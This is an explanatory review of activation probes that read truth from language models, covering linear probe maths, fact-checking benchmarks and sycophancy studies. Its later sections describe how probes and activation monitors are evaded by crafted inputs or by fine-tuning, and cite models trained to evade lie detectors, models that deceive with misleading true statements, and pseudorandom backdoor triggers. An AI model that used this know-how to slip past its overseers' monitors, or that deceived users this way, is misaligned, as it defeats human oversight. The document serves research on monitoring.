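# Adversarial Evasion of Activation Probes and What It Means for Fact Verification

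## How a probe reads a claim's truth from a language model

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from the numbers a language model computes while it processes a text. A truth probe predicts whether a statement is true. A probe-based fact verifier uses a truth probe to label claims true or false and ignores the answer the model would write. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes those numbers anyway, and companies already run them for other purposes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the probes Google DeepMind uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to its Gemini models.

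Someone who wants a probe to give the wrong label might word a claim so that the probe passes it, or train the model further until the probe stops reacting. Judging how reliable the label is in either case takes some knowledge of what a probe measures. It measures only the position of the model's activations along one line in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

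A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each activation has 4,096 numbers, so you can picture it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

Each layer has two parts. An attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's list separately. Neither part replaces the list. Both add their output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. They describe it as a channel through which the layers communicate: a layer reads from the stream, computes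 something and adds the result back, and whatever it adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the sum out. If h₀ is the starting list, the activation after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

A probe reads a model's activations at a particular layer and token. Most truth probes use the last token of the statement, usually the full stop, because each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so no earlier token has access to the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this choice in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked it for TRUE or FALSE. Then they ran it again, replacing one activation at a time with the matching activation from the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. Replacing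 activations over the city's name affected the answer, as expected. Replacing those over the statement's last word and full stop did too, and the activations there seemed to carry information about the whole statement. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, they then probed the full stop at layer 15.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to reading the truth signal only at the last token, because nothing guarantees that it survives intact until then. Their own probe searches all the tokens of a statement.

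### The linear probe

Most truth probes are linear. They compute

score = w · h + b

The probe computes a score, w · h + b, where h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The term w · h is found by multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the products, and the constant b shifts the result up or down. The probe labels the claim true if the score is above a threshold, say 0, and false otherwise. The points that score exactly 0 form a flat boundary through activation space. The weights w point in the truth direction, at least for the data used to fit them.

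The two common ways to get w both start from the model's activations on statements that people have labelled true or false.

Logistic regression converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then adjusts w and b until those numbers match the labels as closely as possible. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) train one probe per layer this way. They first subtract the average activation so that they can leave out b.

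The other method needs no optimisation. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

w = mean(true) − mean(false)

A natural choice of b puts the boundary halfway between the two averages, as *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) does for medical claims.

The better method depends on whether w is meant to sort the examples or to point along the direction of truth. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression uses every example, so it can find a cleaner split when the averages are a poor guide. Marks and Tegmark describe a drawback. If truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature of the statements lies along another that is not at right angles to it, logistic regression will tilt w to cancel the interference.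 The tilted w sorts the examples well but no longer points along truth.

One way to test a probe is to add its direction to the model's activations on false statements and measure how far the model's answer moves towards TRUE. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model calls false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones. With probes trained on statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 in a 13-billion-parameter model and logistic regression scored 0.13, although the two classified statements about equally well. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.55. Two probes can therefore classify statements about equally well while their directions have very different effects on the model's answers.

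### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, averaging (4, 5) for true statements and (−2, −3) for false ones. The difference between these averages is w = (6, 8). Their midpoint is (1, 1), which gives b = −(6 + 8) = −14. The length of w is ‖w‖ = √(36 + 64) = 10, and the distance from an activation h to the boundary is |w · h + b| / ‖w‖.

| Claim | Activation h | Score w · h + b | Verdict | Distance to boundary |
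|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (5, 2) | 30 + 16 − 14 = 32 | true | 3.2 |
| Paris is in Australia | (−3, 1) | −18 + 8 − 14 = −24 | false | 2.4 |

Moving the first activation by (−4, 3), a step of length 5, takes it to (1, 5), where the score is 6 + 40 − 14 = 32, the same as before. Steps at right angles to w don't change the score, whatever their length, and this step is at right angles because 6 × (−4) + 8 × 3 = 0. A shorter step, of just over 3.2 in the direction opposite to w, changes the verdict.

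In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct there are 4,095 independent directions at right angles to w. The model can represent anything at all along them and the score will not register it. (The distance to the boundary is a distance between activations. It does not tell anyone how many words of a claim would have to change to cover it.)

The score has other limits too. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that it is a distance from a boundary and not a probability, and that squeezing it between 0 and 1 does not make it one. A reading of 0.5 may mean that the model is unsure, or that the probe is poor. Barez and colleagues add that an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Later layers may never use it. Researchers can test for use by deleting the part of h that lies along w,

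h̃ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

and watching whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the model was using what they removed. If it doesn't, little follows, because the model may hold the same information somewhere else.

### Counting a probe's errors

A fact verifier exists mainly to catch false claims, so it helps to reverse the sign of the score and let the probe raise a flag when the reversed score is high. The true positive rate is the share of false claims that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of true claims that it flags by mistake. Suppose a probe scores 100 false and 100 true claims:

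| Threshold | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 20 | 90% | 20% |
| 10 | 70 | 5 | 70% | 5% |
| 20 | 40 | 1 | 40% | 1% |

Raising the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the best setting depends on how common false claims are. Among 10,000 claims of which 100 are false, the middle setting catches 70 of the false ones and wrongly flags 495 true ones, so only about one flag in eight is correct. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes monitor mostly harmless traffic, give false alarms the most weight when choosing a threshold.

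AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a probe's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If three false claims (the positive cases) have reversed scores of 24, 10 and −5, and three true claims have −32, −12 and 2, the false claim scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every pair the wrong way round.

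AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a probe can keep its AUROC after a change to the model and still be useless at the threshold its operator chose. For example, adding 40 to all six scores leaves the AUROC at 0.89, but a threshold of 0 then flags every claim.

### The early truth probes

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) expected truth to show up in activations because keeping track of what is false helps a model predict the next word. For example, a text that has just stated that the sun orbits the Earth is likely to go on to correct itself. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) later built a one-layer model that learns to track truth, training it on text where true statements appear alongside true ones and false alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts,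 and only much later separated true from false along a line, which improved its predictions.

Azaria and Mitchell's probe was a small neural network rather than a linear probe. They used activations from 6,084 statements about six topics, each time training the probe on five topics and testing it on the remaining one. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that it failed on statements containing the word "not".

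To address that criticism, Marks and Tegmark wrote plain statements to fixed templates, added their negations, and tested whether a linear probe trained on one set would work on another. It mostly did, and worked better in larger models. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether the probes could have picked up on wording alone by training classifiers on just the words. On most of the datasets, these did about as well as chance. When trained on statements about cities and their negations, then tested on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, the words-only classifier scored 0.50, whereas the probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99.

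Probes can fail when a statement is reversed or negated. A probe trained on "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y" got 7% right in the 13-billion-parameter model, close to the 0% of the words-only classifier. In the 70-billion-parameter model it got 55%. Poulis and colleagues found a similar reversal within a single model. Their probes for simple statements about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 they had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions. The problem went away in the middle layers. In the early layers, the probes were detecting something closer to whether the city and country go together than to whether the statement was true.

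The 2023 results hold up for simple factual statements, in large enough models and at well-chosen layers. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that tests on such statements cannot show whether a probe detects what is true or what is commonly believed, which is a serious gap for a fact verifier.

### Three ways to be wrong, and evasion

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use the false claim "The city of Bissau is in Congo" (Bissau is the capital of Guinea-Bissau). Quite different things can go wrong with this claim.

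| What goes wrong | Model represents the claim as | Model's written answer | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe misreads the model | false | false | true |
| The model is wrong about the world | true | true | true |
| The answer departs from what the model represents | false | true | false |

When the model's representation of a claim is wrong, a better probe doesn't help, because it would only reproduce the mistake more reliably. A probe is useful when the model's answer differs from what it represents as true. But someone who sees only that the verdict and the answer disagree cannot tell whether the answer departs from the representation or the probe has misread the model. The table also omits the possibility that the model may have had no training data about Bissau and may represent the claim as neither true nor false. A two-way probe will still label such a claim true or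 false.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) sorts disagreements between a probe and the model's answer by how confident each was. It calls a case "deception" when the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong, but disclaims any view about the model's intentions. Such cases were rare on two of the three question sets, where most disagreements arose because the probe or the model was unsure. They were common on the third, but so were probe errors. The models tested, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, are small and old, so the proportions are probably a poor guide to current systems, but it is still a mistake to read every disagreement as a lie.

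Evading a probe means shifting its score to the desired side of the decision threshold without changing the property it should detect. For example, the probe may label the claim that Bissau is a Congolese city as true while the model still represents it as false. A text can also cause the model itself to represent the claim as true. The probe then reads the model correctly, so it has not been evaded, but the verifier's label is just as wrong. Addressing evasion requires a better probe, but that would not correct the second error, which requires evidence from outside the model.

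A probe's score can change in two ways. The first is through a crafted input, which is text that someone writes or chooses to change the verdict. The model, w and b stay fixed, so the writer can reach only those activations that some text produces. The second is through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights, so the same text produces a different activation. A frozen probe, which keeps its old w and b, may then measure a direction that no longer tracks truth. Its operator can refit it on the changed model's activations. If the refitted probe separates true claims from false ones again, the information survived in a form the old probe could not read. If it fails, the information may be gone, or the model may hold it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

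## The case for trusting the probe over the model's answer

People who would trust a probe over a model's answer point to how easily the answer changes. A verifier that simply asks a model whether a claim is true gets a reply that depends on the wording of the question, the order of the options and any opinion the user has mentioned. None of these has any bearing on the claim. On this view, the activations may keep separating true claims from false ones even while the answer moves. (Rewording the claim, or surrounding it with a conversation, can shift the activations too.)

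A model's answer can change when the user states a belief. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models 12,165 yes/no questions from Chinese web searches, with and without a line stating what the user believed. Answers changed most in DeepSeek-V3.2 with its reasoning mode off. When the user's belief was wrong, 12.1% of that model's correct answers became wrong and 18.4% became "uncertain". But no model's overall accuracy fell by more than 5.2 points, so many other answers must have become correct after the model read a false belief. Some of the changes probably reflect instability rather than deference to the user.

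### An early test with misleading prompts

The idea of reading truth from activations when the answer is unreliable goes back to Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), finds a truth direction without labels. It writes each yes/no question out twice, once with the answer Yes (x⁺) and once with No (x⁻), and subtracts each group's average activation so that the words "Yes" and "No" don't give the game away. Then it looks for a probe p that minimises

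[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for two opposite answers. The second rules out the trivial solution of giving both answers 0.5.

To mislead the models, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the CCS probe on the same model's activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result fits the case for trusting the probe, but it comes from one model. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the six models, so those models could not test whether a probe stays accurate when a model's answers get worse. A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed that CCS can pick up whatever feature is most prominent in the text instead of what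 the model knows.

### Claims that fact-checkers have ruled on

Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test for a fact verifier in *Latent Fact-Checking*. They used 11 open models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters and three sets of real claims. FACTors collects claims from 39 fact-checking organisations. LIAR has short political statements that the site PolitiFact rated on a six-step scale, which the researchers reduced to true and false. AVeriTeC pairs each claim with evidence from the web.

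Their method has four steps:

1. Add a multiple-choice line to a claim, asking whether it is true or false. Run the model twice, once with "True" filled in as the answer and once with "False", and randomise which of the letters A and B stands for which.
2. Average the last-token activations for each answer and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction v.
3. Run the bare claim, with no question attached, and project its last-token activation onto v.
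4. Train a small neural network on labelled claims to turn that projection into a verdict.

The network receives a full-length list of numbers, but each is a fixed multiple of the claim's position along v. The verdict therefore depends only on that position, as it does for a linear probe.

For each dataset, they used 200 claims for training and another 100 for testing. They first set aside 60 of the training claims to choose the layer. They compared the probe with prompting the same model, both directly and after showing it some labelled examples. The table gives the probe's accuracy next to that of the better prompt.

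| Model | FACTors: prompt | FACTors: probe | LIAR: prompt | LIAR: probe | AVeriTeC: prompt | AVeriTeC: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
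| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

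The probe beat both prompts in all 11 models on FACTors and in 10 on LIAR, but in only 5 on AVeriTeC. With 100 test claims, an accuracy of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the pattern across models is stronger evidence than any single model's result.

However, the comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it learned from 200 labelled claims and the prompts used few or none. Barcelos and colleagues also did not compare the probe with a classifier trained only on the words of the same claims, as *How High Is 0.6?* did for earlier probes. That check would have been useful, because false claims that reach fact-checkers may be worded differently from true ones. The 270-million-parameter Gemma can't have stored many facts about politics or health, yet its probe scored 0.67 on FACTors, against 0.77 for a model 44 times larger.

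### When the evidence lies outside the model

Barcelos and colleagues attribute the poor result on AVeriTeC to its labels, which depend on documents that fact-checkers found on the web. A plausible claim can be false according to those documents, but the activation of a bare claim reflects only the claim's wording and what the model learned in training. For the three models with about a billion parameters, going from 10 training claims to 200 left accuracy on AVeriTeC between 55% and 60%, while accuracy on FACTors rose from roughly 60% to 75%.

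This explanation seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't account for the larger models, where prompting did better than the probe. Barcelos and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the missing documents with stored knowledge, but the probe reads the activations of those same models. Perhaps a question leads a model to use facts that it doesn't use when it processes a bare claim. Whatever the reason, AVeriTeC is the closest of the three datasets to news checking, and a probe can't recover a document that the model has never processed.

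Directions taken from FACTors and tested on LIAR, or the reverse, lost 5% to 10% of their original accuracy. Directions from AVeriTeC did worse, losing up to 20% on FACTors in models such as Gemma 3 12B and giving inconsistent results on LIAR. A 20% loss would lower that model's probe from 0.77 to about 0.62, below the 0.69 that prompting achieved.

Probes work better on larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on up to a million statements, arranged in pairs that differ only in the answer, such as which branch of the US military a person served in. AUROC rose from 0.82 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.94 on the largest (72 billion). The probe on the largest model needed 240 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best score, while the probe on the smallest needed 8,200. Larger models also give better answers, though,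 so a better probe does not necessarily have a bigger advantage over the model's answer.

### The model that always answered YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give what looks like a clear example of knowledge that a model has but doesn't express. They showed Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The conclusion was valid in half of the 1,200 trials, and in the other half one small edit had made it invalid. The model answered YES every time. A linear probe on its activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, even though each test used a logical structure absent from the probe's training data.

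Before a language model writes a word, it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Villuri and colleagues then subtracted the logit for NO from the logit for YES. The difference was positive in all 1,200 trials, which is why the model always answered YES, but it was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Without any probe, this difference distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the cut-off from zero to a better value raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, and letting the model reason at length raised its accuracy to 90%, matching the probe.

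Most of the "hidden" verdict was therefore already in the model's output, but a badly placed threshold obscured it. The probe's remaining advantage in AUROC shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters. A probe still correctly judged 63% of the 82 trials that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong. But part of the probe's success came from how plausible the conclusions sounded, since a probe reached 0.82 even without the premises.

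The numbers from these logic exercises in small models won't carry over directly to facts about the world, but the lesson about method does. Anyone who claims that a probe beats the model's answer should first compare the probe with the model's own logits, using a fitted threshold. Barcelos and colleagues did not make this comparison, and several of the small models in their table score close to 0.5 when prompted, which a misplaced threshold would also produce.

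### Answers changed to please a user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. If a model agrees with a claim that it still represents internally as false, a probe should reveal the mismatch. Trusting the probe over the model's answer should help most in this situation.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested it on Llama-3.3-70B. They asked the model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. Then they repeated the questions, adding a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular option. The model switched to the user's answer in 8.5% of cases. They paired each of these with a case where the user favoured the option the model had already chosen, so the model agreed with the user in both.

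Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four, but on the changed answers their AUROC was about 0.55, close to guessing. A probe trained on all of this data, including the changed answers, did well on every category. So the activations contain information that distinguishes the changed answers, but the operator needs labelled examples of sycophancy to train a probe that detects it.

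Ying and colleagues could predict such failures from the directions of the probes. For two probes with weights a and b, they computed

similarity = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

where Σ (the covariance matrix) records how the test activations vary and vary together. This is the usual cosine of the angle between two directions, except that dimensions where the activations barely vary count for little. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of data did on another, against 56% for the ordinary cosine.

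The problem seems to get worse when developers turn a base model, which only predicts text, into a chat assistant. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on changed answers in the base versions of both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues conclude that chat training moves sycophantic answers away from other falsehoods in activation space.

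When a model changes its answer to match a user's suggestion, calling the new answer a lie assumes that the model still represents its first answer as true. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* On a mix of right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the same suggestion came from a credible source, such as a textbook, the figures rose to 27% and 98%. Telling the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see their answers made little difference. Shapira and colleagues argue that the models mostly treat the user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight.

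If they are right, a model's representation may change along with its answer, and a probe that reads it correctly will repeat the user's mistake. A score of 0.55 is about equally consistent with that account and with a lie that the probe missed. The result may also depend on the model. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), a probe on one Llama-based reasoning model detected the shift towards a user's wrong answer 15.2 points more accurately than a classifier that read only the text. In two Qwen models, the gap was 3 to 5 points even for the strongest shifts.

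### Errors inside long answers

The case for trusting the probe has better support when a model writes several paragraphs and gets some details wrong. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model wrote them. A Claude model produced the labels by searching the web for each detail.

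On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe detected invented details better than semantic entropy, which has the model continue the same text several times and measures how much the continuations differ in meaning. The probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the correct details by mistake, the probe caught 65% of the invented ones and semantic entropy caught 39%. Results were more mixed on short trivia questions. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a simple measure of uncertainty about the next token had an AUROC of 0.94, slightly ahead of the linear probe's 0.92.

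Obeso and colleagues also tried asking the models whether sentences they had just written contained a hallucination. This worked fairly well for trivia, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89, but the AUROCs fell to between 0.58 and 0.68 for long answers. Fine-tuning the models to answer this question barely helped. Judging whole sentences isn't quite the same task as flagging single details, but the gap is large, and it appears in a model far bigger than any Villuri and colleagues tested.

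A fact verifier usually checks text that someone else wrote, so it is encouraging that probes did nearly as well on other models' writing, typically scoring within 0.02 to 0.04 of their score on their own model's writing. The labels were noisy, though. The labelling system missed about a fifth of the errors planted to test it. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for production use.

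### Hidden knowledge or better calibration

The main objection to this view is that a probe can be more accurate than the model's answer without revealing anything the model withheld. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that the probe and the answer mostly disagree where one of them has low confidence. They attribute much of the probe's advantage to calibration, meaning how well confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated probe gives each of 100 answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70 should be right. For GPT-J, the probe was well calibrated, but the model's own answers were reasonably well calibrated on only one of three question sets.

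The advantage varied widely. GPT-J's probe scored 62.5% against 61.8% for the model's answers on BoolQ, a set of general yes/no questions, but 71.0% against 50.4% on CREAK, a set of true and false assertions. Some of the advantage comes from training, since the probes were trained on labelled examples and the model was not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

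Defenders of probes can accept nearly all of this. A fact verifier needs scores that separate true claims from false ones, and it doesn't matter to the user whether those scores come from a suppressed belief or from better calibration. Training a linear probe also takes much less compute than training a whole model, and it doesn't change the model's behaviour. A stronger objection is that the answers contained information the probes lacked, so a verifier that ignores the answers can lose accuracy. On the science questions, a weighted average of GPT-J's probe and its answer was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the probe and 84.1% for the answer.

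## The case that a probe fails once someone works against it

The favourable results for probes come from claims that were not written to fool them and models that were not trained to do so. Critics argue that these results predict little about how well a probe will work once someone tries to fool it. Their basic argument is an application of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become unreliable when people make it a target. Three other arguments concern possible limits on what a probe can detect at all.

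### Goodhart's law applied to a probe

The argument has four steps:

1. On labelled claims, a probe's score goes up and down with some property, such as whether the model represents a claim as true. That correlation is a fact about those claims and that model.
2. Somebody then chooses texts, or adjusts the model's weights, for their effect on the score.
3. Many different activations give the wanted score. The property has changed in some of them and not in others, and the score is the same in both cases.
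4. The search stops at whichever of these it reaches first. If the property is harder to change than the score, it will probably stay as it was.

Good results on ordinary claims offer little protection against someone trying to fool the probe. Suppose the score is S = T + E, where T depends on truth and E on everything else about the text. Suppose also that T and E vary independently, with the same distribution around zero. Among ordinary claims that score 10, T averages 5, so a high score is evidence of truth. But someone can take a false claim with T = −5 and raise E to 15, which also gives a score of 10 while T stays at −5.

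The argument fails if the behaviour cannot occur without the activation pattern that the probe detects. In that case, any text or set of weights that the optimiser can reach and that produces the behaviour would also push w · h + b past the threshold, so the optimiser could avoid triggering the probe only by stopping the behaviour.

There is some evidence that models use the patterns probes detect. Marks and Tegmark changed a model's answers by adding a probe's direction to its activations. But this shows only that the pattern can change the answer, not that the model needs it, and fine-tuning may give the model another way to reach the same answer. It is more plausible that the model needs the pattern when an attacker only crafts inputs, because they don't change the weights.

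It is also more plausible for a probe that monitors the model's own conduct than for a fact verifier. A model may have to keep track of the truth to lie well, and a probe might detect that. But when an outsider writes a false claim, the model doesn't have to keep track of the truth, and the claim is false whatever activations it produces.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) cites earlier research showing that inputs optimised against monitors of a model's activations can get past them. The paper also reports that training can suppress a probe's signal while the unwanted behaviour continues, though the outcome depends partly on whether the operator keeps refitting the probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to evade the paper's own method, and recommends using that method as one signal in an audit, alongside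 other checks.

An opponent can sometimes evade a truth probe without manipulating its score. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Even a perfect truth probe will pass such statements.

### Properties that go along with truth

A probe learns to predict labels, and Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that truth is only one of many properties that would predict them. People can label a claim only if they agree on whether it is true, so the training data leaves out disputed claims, such as whether a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment. Most of the remaining claims are well known and easy to look up, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by scientists" would do about as well on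 them as a probe for truth. Better data can rule out only some of these alternatives.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. Probes trained on other topics classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they got 37% to 41% right, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to between 53% and 60%, so the probes had not learned to detect truth.

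Checking for logical consistency, as CCS does, doesn't solve the problem. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

so "true and commonly believed" passes the consistency test as well as "true" does. When Levinstein and Herrmann ran CCS on plain statements and their negations, the probe at the last layer gave the plain ones an average of 0.97 and the negated ones 0.04. Its accuracy was 55%. It had mostly learned to detect the word "not".

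An accurate probe may not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong, then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he believes they are wrong. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore argue that a representation should be accurate and coherent, work uniformly across subjects, and help produce the model's output before we call it a belief.

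A probe can verify facts even if what it reads isn't a belief of the model's. But once someone works against the probe, it matters whether the model uses what the probe reads. If the model doesn't use it, training can change it without affecting anything else the model does, so the condition that would defeat the Goodhart argument doesn't hold.

Tests by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, support the worry about rival properties. They asked models questions such as whether the Earth is a globe. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther. They scored both answers with probes from earlier research, first with each answer placed after the instructions that had produced it, then with both placed after the role's instructions. To set truth against obedience, they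 also told the model to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and compared the correct but disobedient "(13)" with the obedient but wrong "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B, with correct answers as the positive cases.

| What the probe's training examples contrast | Role-play, each answer after its own instructions | Role-play, both answers after the role's instructions | Truth against obedience |
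|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the last column, the older probes almost always ranked false answers that followed instructions above true answers that didn't. To train the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions where the instructions demand the wrong answer, so that following instructions no longer coincided with telling the truth. Its perfect score on the obedience test was therefore expected, but its better result on role-play is encouraging. The researchers expect to find other properties that probes confuse with truth. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe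 scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 on role-play when both answers followed the role's instructions.

Levinstein and Herrmann's argument does apply to everyday factual claims. Common belief is correct about most of them, so a probe that detects either truth or common belief gives the right label. But a probe for common belief mislabels popular misconceptions, which are among the claims people most want checked. An opponent can also exploit any property that the probe detects in place of truth. Still, the argument concerns what training data can rule out and doesn't prove that no probe could track truth. The new probe suggests that researchers can remove a particular confusion once they have found it.

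### Triggers that look like coin flips

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) makes the more ambitious claim that for some models, no efficient probe can do better than chance. Haralambiev calls a model a "liar" if it represents its behaviour as harmful and conceals this, and a "fanatic" if it represents the same behaviour as good. On this account, probes work by detecting a liar's internal conflict, which a fanatic lacks.

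The proof uses a tool from cryptography called a pseudorandom function. Such a function, F_k, takes a text and a secret key k and returns bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from coin flips without the key. Pseudorandom functions exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which is a standard assumption. The model in the proof has k built into its weights and misbehaves on a text x whenever the first bit of F_k(x) is 1. About half of all texts trigger the misbehavior, in no pattern that someone without the key could find.

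Suppose an efficient algorithm could predict these triggers with an accuracy of ½ + δ, where δ is large enough to measure. We could give it a model built on an unknown function G and check its predictions on new texts. They would be right more than half the time if G is pseudorandom, but only half the time on average if G is truly random. We could therefore use the algorithm to distinguish pseudorandom functions from truly random ones, which the assumption rules out.

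This works for an algorithm that has only the new text. A probe also reads activations that the model computed with the key. The model has to compute whether a text is a trigger before it can misbehave, so the result must be somewhere in its later activations, where a probe might find it. Haralambiev concedes in an appendix that the proof treats the network's computation as a black box, and that extending it to someone who can look inside is a conjecture. The proof also doesn't depend on belief, because a liar's triggers would be just as hard to predict if a pseudorandom function chose them.

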